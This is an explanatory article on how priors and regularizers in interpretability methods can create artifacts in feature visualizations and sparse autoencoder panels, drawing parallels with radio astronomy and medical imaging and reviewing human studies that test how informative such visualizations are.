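# Guarding interpretability images against artifacts with checks from astronomy, microscopy and medical imaging

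## Why some images depend on assumptions as well as data

An interpretability image is any picture that researchers offer as evidence of what a neural network computes. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from large tables of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program does well on examples. Nobody writes down the rules it follows. Interpretability is the study of what such networks have learned, and many of its results are pictures, such as a synthetic image that excites one part of the network or a heat map laid over a photograph. Software computes most of these pictures, often using assumptions about what a reasonable picture looks like, because the result would be unreadable without them. These assumptions can create artifacts, which are features of the image that come from the method and are not present in the object being imaged.

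Radio astronomers, microscopists and medical imagers have worried about artifacts for much longer than interpretability researchers have, and they have built routine checks against them. How much those checks can help with neural networks depends on how similar the problem of artifacts is there to the one in these older fields.

### Inverse problems and priors

A forward problem runs from causes to effects, such as predicting an X-ray scanner's readings from a patient's body. An inverse problem runs from the readings back to the body. In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out what makes a problem well-posed: a solution exists, it is unique, and it changes continuously with the data. Many inverse problems in imaging are ill-posed because several different objects would have produced the same readings. Imagers sometimes create this ambiguity themselves for good reasons, as when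 a hospital skips some measurements to shorten an MRI scan.

In the smallest example, an instrument measures only the total brightness of two pixels, and the reading is 10. The pairs (5, 5), (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7, 3) all fit the reading exactly, and so does (110, −100) if negative brightness is allowed. Measuring the total more precisely would not help, because the sum carries no information about the difference between the pixels. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) describes objects that leave no trace in the measurements as "invisible" to the imaging system.

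To get a single picture, the imager has to choose among those that fit the data by adding a prior, an assumption about what a plausible picture looks like. An imager who expects smooth images might penalize the squared difference between neighbouring pixels. The penalty is then 0 for (5, 5), 16 for (7, 3) and 100 for (10, 0), so the imager picks (5, 5). An imager who expects a few bright points on a dark background might instead penalize the number of lit pixels. The penalty is then 2 for (5, 5) and 1 each for (10, 0) and (0, 10), which narrows infinitely many answers to two but leaves those two tied. All three of these pictures fit the reading perfectly, so if the object was really one bright point, comparing the smooth picture with the reading can't reveal that it puts light in a dark pixel.

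Small differences between priors matter too. A count of lit pixels is awkward for a computer, because it stays the same under most small adjustments and so gives an optimizer no direction to move in. The usual stand-in adds up the absolute brightnesses instead, and it also goes by the name of a sparsity penalty. On the two-pixel problem it comes to 10 for (5, 5) and 10 for (10, 0), so it does not separate them at all. (The tie is special to this case. If the instrument were twice as sensitive to the second pixel, so that $x_1 + 2x_2 = 10$, the smallest total would be at (0, 5), with one pixel lit.)

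### Balancing the data against the prior

In practice software often handles data and prior together, by searching for the image with the lowest score on a combined formula. The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT), a network of radio dishes that spans much of the globe, used such formulas among other methods to make its images of the black hole in the galaxy M87. Its collaboration gives the general form in *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019):

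$$J(I) = \sum_D \alpha_D\, \chi^2_D(I) \;-\; \sum_R \beta_R\, S_R(I)$$

Here $I$ is a candidate image. Each $\chi^2_D$ is a data-fit term. To compute it, the software calculates what the instrument would have recorded if $I$ were the true sky, compares that with the actual data, and scales the squared mismatch by the expected noise. A value near 1 means that the image fits about as well as the noise allows. Each $S_R$ is a regularizer, the term that enforces a prior. It has a minus sign because it is larger for images that match the prior better. The weights $\alpha_D$ and $\beta_R$ set how much each data-fit term and each regularizer count. Astronomers have tried regularizers that favour smoothness, sparsity (in the image itself or in its changes from pixel to pixel) and high entropy, which roughly means staying close to a plain reference image.

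Bhadra and colleagues write the medical version as $C_d + \lambda C_p$, where $C_d$ is the data-fit term, $C_p$ is the penalty, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. They also interpret this sum in terms of probability. If an object's probability before any measurement is proportional to $\exp(-\lambda C_p)$, and the probability of the noise is proportional to $\exp(-C_d)$, then the object with the lowest total is the most probable one given the data. The EHT paper, however, says that results from its methods do not typically have a formal probabilistic interpretation.

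The two pixels show what the weight does. If the data-fit term is the squared error in the sum, and the penalty is $\lambda(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, which favours dim images, the best solution sets each pixel to $10/(2+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 2$ each pixel is 2.5, so the picture accounts for only half of the measured light, and a check of the fit would reveal the error. With $\lambda = 0.01$ each pixel is 4.98 and the fit is nearly perfect, but the light is still split evenly, as it is for any $\lambda$ above zero. Reducing the weight keeps the prior from contradicting the data, but the prior still determines everything the data leave open.

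Some assumptions shape an image without appearing in the formula as a regularizer. The EHT collaboration names the ban on negative brightness and the limit on the field of view as two strong constraints, and warns that a badly chosen field of view can create false structure. It also says that data preparation and the choice of optimizer can matter as much as the regularizer. In medical imaging, the prior may come from a neural network that learned what bodies look like from earlier scans. This is risky when a patient has an abnormality unlike anything in the training set, and Bhadra and colleagues name false structures from an inaccurate prior as a serious concern.

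### How a radio interferometer samples the sky

The EHT is a radio interferometer, so it has no lens that forms a picture. Two dishes record the same incoming waves, and a computer correlates the recordings to get a complex number called a visibility, which gives the strength and position of one striped pattern in the brightness of the sky. The fineness of the stripes is the spatial frequency. Dishes far apart measure fine stripes and dishes close together measure broad ones, while the direction of the line between them sets the stripes' orientation. If astronomers had every spatial frequency, they could add the stripes up into an image with a Fourier transform, but they have only a few. An array of $N$ stations yields at most $N(N-1)/2$ visibilities at a time, so the seven stations that observed M87 in April 2017 could yield at most 21. Those seven stood at only five sites, which leaves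 ten distinct long-distance pairs. The Earth's rotation adds more spatial frequencies, because the line between two dishes changes its apparent length and direction as the planet turns. Each pair therefore covers part of an ellipse of spatial frequencies. Large gaps remain, and the EHT paper says that reconstructed images are "not unique".

### Three kinds of interpretability image

A feature visualization is an image that an optimizer creates to make one unit of a network respond strongly. A unit is either a neuron or a channel, a set of neurons that apply the same test at different places in the image. The optimizer typically starts from random noise and adjusts it step by step. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert report that the result without constraints is mostly meaningless fine-grained noise, and that a useful picture needs some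 prior, regularizer or constraint. They concede that with the strongest priors, which are learned from real photographs, it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior.

The likeness to the telescope's formula is close to literal here. Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi, in *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), look for the image $x$ that minimizes

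$$\mathcal{R}_{\alpha}(x) + \mathcal{R}_{TV^{\beta}}(x) + C\,\ell(\Phi(x), \Phi_0)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the network's response to the image, $\Phi_0$ is the response they want, $\ell$ measures the mismatch, and the two $\mathcal{R}$ terms penalize unnatural-looking images. The constant $C$ trades the one against the other. There is one difference that the notation hides. An astronomer knows the noise, and therefore knows roughly how good the fit ought to be. When the aim is simply the strongest possible response from a unit, there is no such mark, and the balance between response and naturalness is left largely to the researcher's eye.

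A saliency map starts from a real input and is a heat map of the parts that supposedly drove the network's output. In its simplest form, it shows, for every pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, note that different methods can produce substantially different explanations of the same prediction. The telescope's formula fits this case worst, because a simple saliency map involves no search through candidate images and no regularizer. The assumption is in the rule that divides credit among the pixels.

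The newest of the three comes from sparse autoencoders. As a network processes an input, its units take on values called activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns to rewrite a list of activations as a combination of a few features, which it draws from a much longer list that it has also learned. What a reader sees is usually a panel for one feature, with the passages or images on which that feature is strongest and a short label that a person or a language model wrote. Barez and colleagues give the standard training objective, averaged over many activations, as

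$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

with $h$ for the activations, $z$ for the strength of each feature, and $D$ for the step that turns features back into activations. The first term is a data-fit term. The second is a regularizer, and in fact it is the sum of absolute values from the two-pixel example.

The resemblance goes beyond notation because an SAE normally has more features than there are activations to explain. This leaves more unknowns than measurements, as with two pixels and one sum. Suppose two features are identical and an activation of 10 has to be divided between them. The penalty is the same for every division, and it lowers the total to $10 - \lambda/2$. Researchers call this reduction shrinkage, and some later designs avoid it by capping the number of active features instead. A cap does not make the answer unique, though. Barez and colleagues point out that when features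 overlap heavily, several different sparse combinations can produce the same activations.

### Missing data and an undefined target

The astronomers have too few measurements, but a researcher who holds a network's weights can record every activation for any input. Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists this first among the advantages of studying artificial networks over brains. Researchers can also alter any part of the network and run it again, while astronomers cannot alter a galaxy. Interpretability studies still involve some sampling because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out, any actual study records a finite number of runs. But researchers can add runs with more computing time, whereas filling the gaps in the EHT's coverage takes another telescope.

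Interpretability lacks an agreed definition of what its images should show. The sky around M87 has some brightness at every point, and an image of it is right to the extent that it matches. The word "feature" has no comparable referent. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several uses of the word, including single neurons, directions in activation space, and nodes in a circuit (a subset of components that supposedly carries out some behaviour), and traces the confusion to "genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) separates two further senses, the internal state that represents something and the content it represents, much as "word" can mean either the ink or the meaning. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept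 and has a causal bearing on it, but add that such a structure may be one of several for the same concept. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), satisfying formal definitions remain elusive.

Whether something in an image is an artifact depends on what the image is supposed to show. For example, unconstrained feature visualization produces a noisy image. If the image is supposed to show whatever excites the unit most, the noise is part of the correct answer, and a regularizer that removes it makes the result inaccurate. But if the image is supposed to show what the unit responds to in ordinary photographs, the noise is an artifact and should be removed. Recording more activations can't determine which of these the image should show.

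*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests a partial solution, which is for researchers to specify which questions about the network an explanation has to answer, which forms of explanation they will admit, and how they will score errors. Finding the best explanation then becomes an ordinary inference problem, though it can still have more than one solution. If a network contains redundant pathways, each sufficient on its own for the behaviour under study, incompatible explanations can fit equally well. The remedy in that case is to test the network further, usually with better-targeted interventions. If the problem is instead that too many explanations are admissible, the paper recommends restricting the class, which it calls regularization. Interpretability researchers, like imagers, then rely partly on a prior. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) reaches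 a similar conclusion about SAE features, which it calls "underdetermined" as mechanisms.

Not having a definition of a feature probably limits some of the imagers' checks much more than others. Researchers can check whether two runs of a method agree without a theory of what a feature is. They need ground truth, a correct answer known independently of the method, to check whether the method recovered the right answer, and for most networks somebody would have to build that in. So researchers need to test the comparison with astronomy and medicine separately for each practice. They have already tried some of the practices on networks, but the case for transferring others still rests on argument alone.

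## How feature visualizations are made and where the prior enters

A feature visualization comes from a search that scores each candidate image by how strongly a unit responds to it, usually with a regularizer added as a prior. Other choices in the search, such as the starting image and the number of steps, can also act as priors.

### Gradient ascent from noise

Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced the basic technique in 2009 under the name activation maximization. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the steps. The researcher picks a unit and freezes the network's weights. Software fills an image $x$ with random noise, feeds it to the network and reads off the unit's activation $a(x)$. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every pixel how much the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly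 brighter. Each pixel moves a small way in the direction that raises the activation:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the step size. Training a network uses the same kind of calculation, but changes the weights instead of the picture. The software repeats the step hundreds or thousands of times.

On its own, this rarely gives a usable picture. Nguyen and his coauthors give an example using the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an older image classifier. The search ends with an image full of very fine detail, which the network confidently classifies as a bell pepper but in which a person can recognize nothing.

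Researchers have only partial explanations for this. Many networks shrink an image as they process it, by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring values, and *Feature Visualization* shows that these operations put checkerboard patterns into the gradient. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) tentatively offers another explanation. It reports average activations of 90 for the five first-layer edge-detecting filters tuned to the coarsest detail and 5.4 for the five tuned to the finest. A later unit that uses both would need stronger connections to the fine filters, and because the gradient passes back through those connections, fine detail would change fastest. Under either explanation, the unit really does respond to the patterns, so they are not a software error.

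### A worked example with two patterns

The effect of a regularizer is easiest to see on a unit simple enough for the search to have an exact answer. Suppose that an image has only two ingredients, a coarse pattern of strength $x_1$ and a fine one of strength $x_2$, and that the unit's response is $w \cdot x$ with $w = (1, 3)$. It is three times as sensitive to the fine pattern. Without a penalty there is no best picture, because strengthening both patterns always raises the response. So the researcher maximizes

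$$w \cdot x - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,x^{\top} P x$$

where $P$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 10, which makes fine detail ten times as costly as coarse. At the maximum the gradient $w - \lambda P x$ is zero, so $x = P^{-1}w/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$ the picture is (1, 0.3). The unit responds most to the fine pattern and the picture shows mostly the coarse one, so a reader who took the picture at face value would get the unit's preference backwards. Had both patterns cost the same, the picture would have been (1, 3).

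In the previous section's two-pixel reconstruction, weakening the penalty at least removed the contradiction with the measurement. Here it doesn't help. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the picture becomes (10, 3), which is brighter but has the same mix. Only $P$ affects the mix, so no value of $\lambda$ above zero reveals the unit's own preference. Someone who knew $P$ could recover that preference, (1, 3), by multiplying the picture by $\lambda P$. This works because the unit is linear and its penalty has an explicit formula. Real units are not linear, and some of the remedies below have no formula to invert.

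The number of steps also affects the picture, so two researchers who stopped at different points would describe this unit differently. If the search starts from a blank image with a step size of 0.05, the picture after one step is (0.05, 0.15), in the same proportion as the unit's sensitivities. After five steps it is (0.23, 0.29), and after ten it is (0.40, 0.30), with the coarse pattern now stronger than the fine one.

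### Penalties and random transformations

The most common penalties act on fine detail, as $P$ does. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Some researchers instead blur the image slightly at each step, which, according to *Feature Visualization*, amounts to a squared penalty that depends on frequency. Both methods weaken real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, reduces this problem somewhat.

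Some regularizers work on individual pixels. Yosinski and colleagues shrink all pixel values slightly at each step so that a few extreme ones don't dominate. They also set to zero the pixels that contribute least to the activation, to show the main object on an empty background. But, as they explain, those background pixels had been changing because the changes raised the activation slightly. An empty background could therefore suggest that a unit ignores an object's surroundings when the software has in fact erased a weak response to them.

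With random transformations, the software instead shifts, rotates and resizes the picture at random before each step, so that only patterns that keep exciting the unit under these changes can build up. For most images in *Feature Visualization*, it shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, at each of 2,560 steps. This removes patterns that depend on exact pixel positions, including much of the noise, but it would also remove the evidence if a unit really did require exact positions. For a linear unit at a fixed place, random shifts act as an implicit frequency penalty. A shift of a few pixels can replace the bright part of a fine stripe with its dark part, so the stripe's effects on the unit cancel on average, but the same shift hardly changes a broad stripe.

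The same article also used preconditioning, which rescales the gradient so that coarse detail develops faster. In the linear example, this would change the search's path but not its result. A real network has many local peaks, so the path can determine which peak the search reaches. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether their preconditioner only sped up the search or also acted as a regularizer. It still seemed to reduce the fine patterns when every other regularizer was switched off.

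These older remedies are still used. *SALVE* (2025) combines random transformations, total variation and a penalty on large pixel values to visualize the features of a sparse autoencoder.

### Learned image generators

Hand-made penalties mostly affect local texture. When an image is optimized for the bell pepper unit with these penalties, it shows several pieces of pepper scattered across the picture. Nguyen and colleagues ask whether the network learned what a whole pepper looks like or only local signs such as shiny green skin. They add that the scattering might instead come from optimizing pixel by pixel, which makes it easy to add another local piece but hard to arrange a coherent whole.

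A learned prior gives a more coherent picture. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), the prior is an image generator, a second network trained to turn a code, which is a list of 4,096 numbers, into an image that resembles a photograph. The search adjusts the code $h$ instead of the pixels to maximize $a(G(h)) - R(h)$, where $G$ is the generator and $R$ keeps the code within a reasonable range. The result can only be an image the generator can produce. Colours become more natural and objects more complete, but this doesn't settle the question about the pepper, because a generator trained on photographs may complete the object by itself.

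Nguyen and colleagues report two cases in which the generator did not hide what the network had learned. In one, they trained CaffeNet on photographs with swapped colour channels, and the visualizations came out in the swapped colours. In the other, they searched for images that would make a captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches with no bird. When they erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network's caption still mentioned a bird, which confirmed that the visualization had exposed a real fault. These cases are good evidence that a generator can let a network's peculiarities show in the colours of an image or in the absence of an object, but neither tests whether a complete-looking object reflects the network or the generator.

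Researchers can also put the prior into the network under study. Adversarial training exposes a network to images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, treat this training as a way to impose a prior on what the network learns, and report that it allows direct visualization of features. According to *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), plain gradient steps on the pixels are enough to produce meaningful pictures of these networks. However, the pictures describe the adversarially trained network, so they are of little help to someone who has to examine a network trained in the ordinary way.

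### A search with no measurements to fit

A telescope image that is too smooth fails to fit the data, but activation maximization has no data-fit term to give such a warning. Nguyen and colleagues say only that the search may stop at a desired activation or after a certain number of steps. (Feature inversion, the task in Mahendran and Vedaldi's formula, is an exception, since it has a given set of activations to match.)

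The highest attainable activation would be a poor target for feature visualization. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied the technique to a model that predicts brain activity. Their optimized images raised the predicted response of a face-selective region about four times as much as a photograph of a face did, and they describe such images as "adversarial super-stimuli".

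With no target value for the prior's strength, researchers have often set it by looking at the results. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four after reviewing the pictures. For the same "gorilla" unit, these four give pictures that range from fine detail to coarse and from a full frame to sparse outlines. They recommend looking at all four together, which at least lets the reader see how much the settings matter.

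Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, visualized features inside a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, and still changed a setting only when the new result looked better. For one setting, which adds noise during the search, neither choice was better across features, so they ran both and reported the better result for each feature. They judged by eye because, they say, the field has no accepted measure of human interpretability. The starting image also carried a prior, since they made it by artificially strengthening the feature inside the diffusion model and having the model generate an image. Without such a start, the search collapsed into noise on every channel they tried. In one case, stronger regularization turned a muddy texture into clean cable-like shapes. These matched the training images that activate the feature most, which is some independent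 support, but the match is weaker evidence when the researchers have chosen among settings by eye.

Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, criticizes the role of readability and calls regularization a "pre-interpretation". Before anyone looks at the picture, the method has already expressed the unit's behaviour in terms of natural images, because the raw result would mean nothing to a person. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that a striking graphic can create a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful. In an example they borrow from the researcher Ferenc Huszár, a unit responds to random static, yet its "optimal" image may be a plain grey square. This is because the average of many static images is grey and can score highest even though no sample of static looks like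 it. So a picture can mislead even without a regularizer, because it shows the peak of a response and gives little information about typical inputs.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert give a reason for using priors besides readability. They regard the fine patterns as a way of exciting neurons that doesn't occur in real life, closely related to the altered images that fool classifiers. To learn how a network behaves in ordinary use, a researcher has to avoid these patterns. Photographs that excite a unit can also mislead, because they contain things that merely accompany the cause. A unit excited by a picture of a bird on a branch might be responding to the branch. They therefore place methods on a spectrum from weak to strong regularization. Weak regularization avoids misleading correlations but has less connection to real use, while strong regularization has more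 connection to real use but a greater risk of misleading correlations.

This is a good argument for having some prior when the question is about ordinary use, but it doesn't establish how strong the prior should be. Researchers can test whether the resulting pictures reflect ordinary use. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) report in *Don't trust your eyes* that networks process feature visualizations very differently from standard input.

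### Taking statistics from real photographs

Later methods replace some of the tuning by eye with statistics from photographs. The most influential is magnitude constrained optimization (MACO). *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced it after they found that the method of Olah and his coauthors fails on newer networks, where it produces pictures with much more fine detail than photographs have. MACO describes the picture as a sum of striped patterns, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its bright stripes). It fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and lets the search change only the phases. This removes the need to set $\lambda$, although random crops and added noise remain.

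For the linear unit above, this constraint is a stronger prior than the penalty. If photographs contain the coarse and fine patterns at strengths of, say, 1 and 0.1, the picture is (1, 0.1) both for a unit with weights (1, 3) and for one with weights (3, 1). The weights determine only the signs. Fel and colleagues justify the constraint with experiments showing that people are more sensitive to phase than to magnitude, so the constraint leaves free the part that matters most for recognizing objects. But if a unit responded to an unusual amount of fine texture, the picture could not show it. They acknowledge a similar limitation, that an informative picture may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images.

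Fel and colleagues compared 500 pictures per method on three networks. MACO's FID, which measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, was 2 to 8 percent lower than the older method's. The difference was much larger when six other classifiers had to recognize the pictures. For one of the networks, they were right on 82 to 97 percent of MACO's pictures and 20 to 64 percent of the older method's. A study with 174 people also favoured MACO. These scores mostly measure how closely a picture resembles photographs of its class, so a picture that accurately showed a quirk of one network could score badly. For a related reason, Fel and colleagues left out methods with learned priors, which they reasoned would inevitably improve the realism scores.

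In further tests by MACO's developers, removing the random crops and the noise raised the target unit's response from about 5 to 11.7 but made the images less realistic, worsening the FID from 208 to 324.5. Researchers still use MACO, for example in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025).

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches activations to those of reference images instead of maximizing them. The reference images are random photographs of a class or, for a unit inside the network, the image patches that excite it most. For each channel in a few layers, the method sorts the activations at all positions from lowest to highest, both for the reference images and for the image being generated. It then adjusts the generated image to reduce the squared difference between the sorted lists. Sorting discards position, so the generated image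 has to match how often each activation level occurs, but not where. An image with twenty dog eyes has too many high values in the eye channels, so the search removes most of the eyes.

This brings back a mismatch term with a natural goal. But the target is the activations that chosen photographs produce in the network, so the term measures similarity to those photographs and brings in the accidental correlations that Olah and his coauthors wanted to avoid. For example, if grass often appears behind birds, the reference photographs for a beak unit will also activate grass channels. Görgün and colleagues recognize this problem and weight each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the unit, so the result also depends on how that relevance is estimated.

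VITAL's reported scores are far above those of earlier methods. ResNet50, a common image classifier, assigned 99.9 percent of VITAL's class pictures to the intended class, against 29.4 percent of MACO's. VITAL also did better when 58 people rated or described the pictures. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, named the correct class for 66.6 percent of VITAL's pictures, 12.9 percent of MACO's and 69.1 percent of real photographs. A method that simply returned its reference photographs would therefore have beaten VITAL on the CLIP test while showing nothing about the network.

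### Diffusion models as priors

The strongest priors now in use come from diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many steps until a realistic image appears. *DEXTER* (2025) leaves the diffusion model unchanged and searches for a text prompt whose image excites the chosen neurons. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) avoids a separate search for each picture by training a small network to arrange image descriptions by how strongly a target responds. It then moves the description of an existing photograph towards the high-response end and has a diffusion model draw the result. Zhao and Wang tested this on predicted responses from seven regions of the human visual system. Their images had better realism scores than an earlier method's for all seven regions, but the predicted increase in activity was larger for three, equal for one and smaller for three, so realism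 was again a poor guide to response.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, come closest to the imagers' own methods. They adapt diffusion posterior sampling, in which each noise-removing step also pushes the image towards agreement with some measurements. In place of the measurement term they put the activation $s(x)$ of a learned feature, so that the method aims to draw images with probability

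$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,\exp(\beta\, s(x))$$

where $p$ is the diffusion model's distribution of natural images. No instrument noise sets the value of $\beta$, so Zhou and colleagues tie it to a target level of activation, and in their experiments they tuned every method to roughly the level that the four most exciting ImageNet photographs reach. That is a sensible stopping point and a clear improvement on tuning by eye, although it remains a convention. The method also draws a sample of images where older ones look for a single peak, which is a reasonable response to the problem of the grey square.

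For 100 features of the vision network DINOv3, pictures made with Zhou and colleagues' method had an average activation of 16.2, against 16.5 for MACO. Four people who did not know which method had made which pictures rated how clear the pictures' shared meaning was. Their average rating was 2.92 out of 4 for Zhou and colleagues' method and 1.92 for MACO. The features have no known correct labels, so the ratings could not measure accuracy. Zhou and colleagues say that a natural-image prior may favour natural-looking explanations and miss evidence that matters to the network but looks unnatural.

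In one of their experiments, they added a second term that rewarded agreement with a fixed text prompt, and increased its influence while keeping the feature's activation nearly constant, between 16.1 and 17.7. The score for agreement with the prompt rose from 4 to 41, and the images' content changed substantially. Quite different images activated this feature about equally, much as several skies can fit the same visibilities, and the prompt determined which of them appeared.

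## Tests of feature visualizations against ordinary images

A feature visualization of a unit in an ordinary trained network can't be checked against a known correct picture, but researchers can still test whether it is informative. If the visualization shows what the unit responds to, a person who has studied it should be able to predict how the unit responds to photographs. The network should also process the visualization much as it processes photographs of the same thing. Researchers have run both tests, with mostly unfavourable results.

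### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people two photographs and asked which one strongly activated a chosen unit in a convolutional neural network (CNN), a common type of image classifier. The other photograph barely activated the unit. Participants could consult nine reference images that activate the unit most and nine that activate it least. These were either synthetic images, made with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, or photographs. The network was Inception-V1, a favourable setting for the method because researchers had done most of their work on feature visualization with it.

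The ten people in the first experiment were right 82 percent of the time (±4 points) with synthetic references and 92 percent (±2 points) with photographs, where the margins are two standard errors. With no references, they scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, the same arrangement gave 72 percent with synthetic references and 91 percent with photographs. The synthetic images clearly carry some information, but how much is uncertain because their scores differed by ten points between the two experiments. Photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included as a simple baseline, did better both times.

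People familiar with such networks did no better than lay people, so inexperience doesn't explain the result. An unlucky choice of units doesn't explain it either. Scores rose only slightly when the experimenters used units picked for their readable visualizations, and participants still did better with photographs.

The photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the questions were about photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want explanations of how units behave on natural images. That is a good answer for questions about ordinary use, but not for someone who wants to know what activates a unit most.

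The questions were also easy, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's responses. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the test online on 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks. Reference photographs helped people more than synthetic references in every network tested with both. This included an adversarially trained network, whose visualizations were more helpful than those of its ordinary counterpart. For two of the networks, they made the questions harder by taking the photographs in them from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell close to chance with synthetic references and also fell sharply with reference photographs, so neither helps much in predicting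 how a unit behaves slightly below its peak.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) exposed a weakness in the two-choice task itself with a control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the most exciting reference photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000, which give almost no information about what the unit responds to. People should then have scored about 50 percent by guessing, but they scored 60.0 percent on ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent on another network, ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues conclude that people can work by elimination, rejecting the photograph that looks like the least exciting references. This inflates scores by different amounts for different networks. ResNet-50 had earlier scored higher than ViT-B/32, 83 percent to 80, but it falls behind once each network's score is measured from its own baseline.

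The advantage of photographs over synthetic pictures probably doesn't come from participants ruling out an answer by matching it to the unexciting references. In Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, some participants saw only exciting references, and they still scored 73 percent with a single photograph, compared with about 64 percent with a single synthetic picture.

To keep people from answering by elimination, Colin and colleagues had them click on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to respond, or describe the feature in their own words. They analysed answers from 377 participants about features from six networks. Each participant saw a synthetic MACO picture together with nine photographs and their heat maps, so the results can't show what the MACO picture added. Participants' sense of understanding was a poor guide to how well they did. They were most confident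 in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, yet that network ranked last for click accuracy and for agreement between different people's descriptions. Because the clicks were scored against a heat map, which is itself an interpretability image, Colin and colleagues rescored them with a second heat-map method. The broad ranking of the networks stayed the same.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

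One argument for synthetic images is that optimization isolates the cause of a response, while photographs also show things that merely accompany it. The two-choice task does not test this argument, which implies that synthetic images should be especially useful for predicting what happens when someone changes an image.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether feature visualizations help people predict how changing an image affects a unit in Inception-V1. They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. One copy had the square where it reduced the unit's response most, and the other had it where the reduction was smallest. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the unit more. Fifty people took part in each of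 five conditions, which differed in the reference images shown: feature visualizations, photographs, a mixture of the two, photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, or no images.

People who saw no references were right 60 percent of the time. Synthetic pictures raised this to 67 percent, and the other three kinds of reference raised it to 66 or 67 percent. So the synthetic pictures helped a little but had no special advantage in revealing causes.

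Even the 67 percent overstates what people learned about the unit. A participant can guess that covering the main object matters more than covering the sky, and always choosing the copy with the main object visible scores 63 percent without any references. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores, because the two lead researchers, who designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

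The result is limited by the use of a square of fixed size, which may miss the part of the image that drives the unit or cover other things along with it. People also did better when the two copies differed more in their effect on the unit. With margins of 3 to 5 points, the experiment rules out a large advantage for synthetic pictures with this method on this task, but it could have missed a small one.

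Newer visualization methods have improved on the older one, but they have not been tested against photographs in the same way. In the study of 174 people that favoured MACO, Fel and colleagues used their own version of the covered-patch task on the output units of three networks. Pictures made with the older method did not help people significantly more than no pictures did. No group saw photographs, so the experiment can't show whether MACO's pictures help as much as photographs do.

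The ratings that favoured VITAL have a similar limitation. For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues asked people how closely a picture resembled the image patches that most excite the unit, which VITAL is designed to match. For most purposes, it would be more useful to show that people predict the unit's behaviour better from a VITAL picture than from the patches themselves.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

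Some tests need no human participants. The simplest is to feed the picture back into the network and compare the unit's response with its response to photographs that activate it strongly. Görgün and colleagues did this for 90 units in ResNet-50, using the 50 photographs that most activate each unit. VITAL pictures activated the unit more strongly than the photographs in about 56 percent of pairings, MACO pictures in 26 percent, and pictures made with the older method in 31 percent. The last two results are surprising because those methods aim for the strongest possible response. Geirhos and colleagues, who also used ResNet-50, report that feature visualizations usually produce much larger activations than photographs do. The two groups used different settings, which evidently affect the strength of the response.

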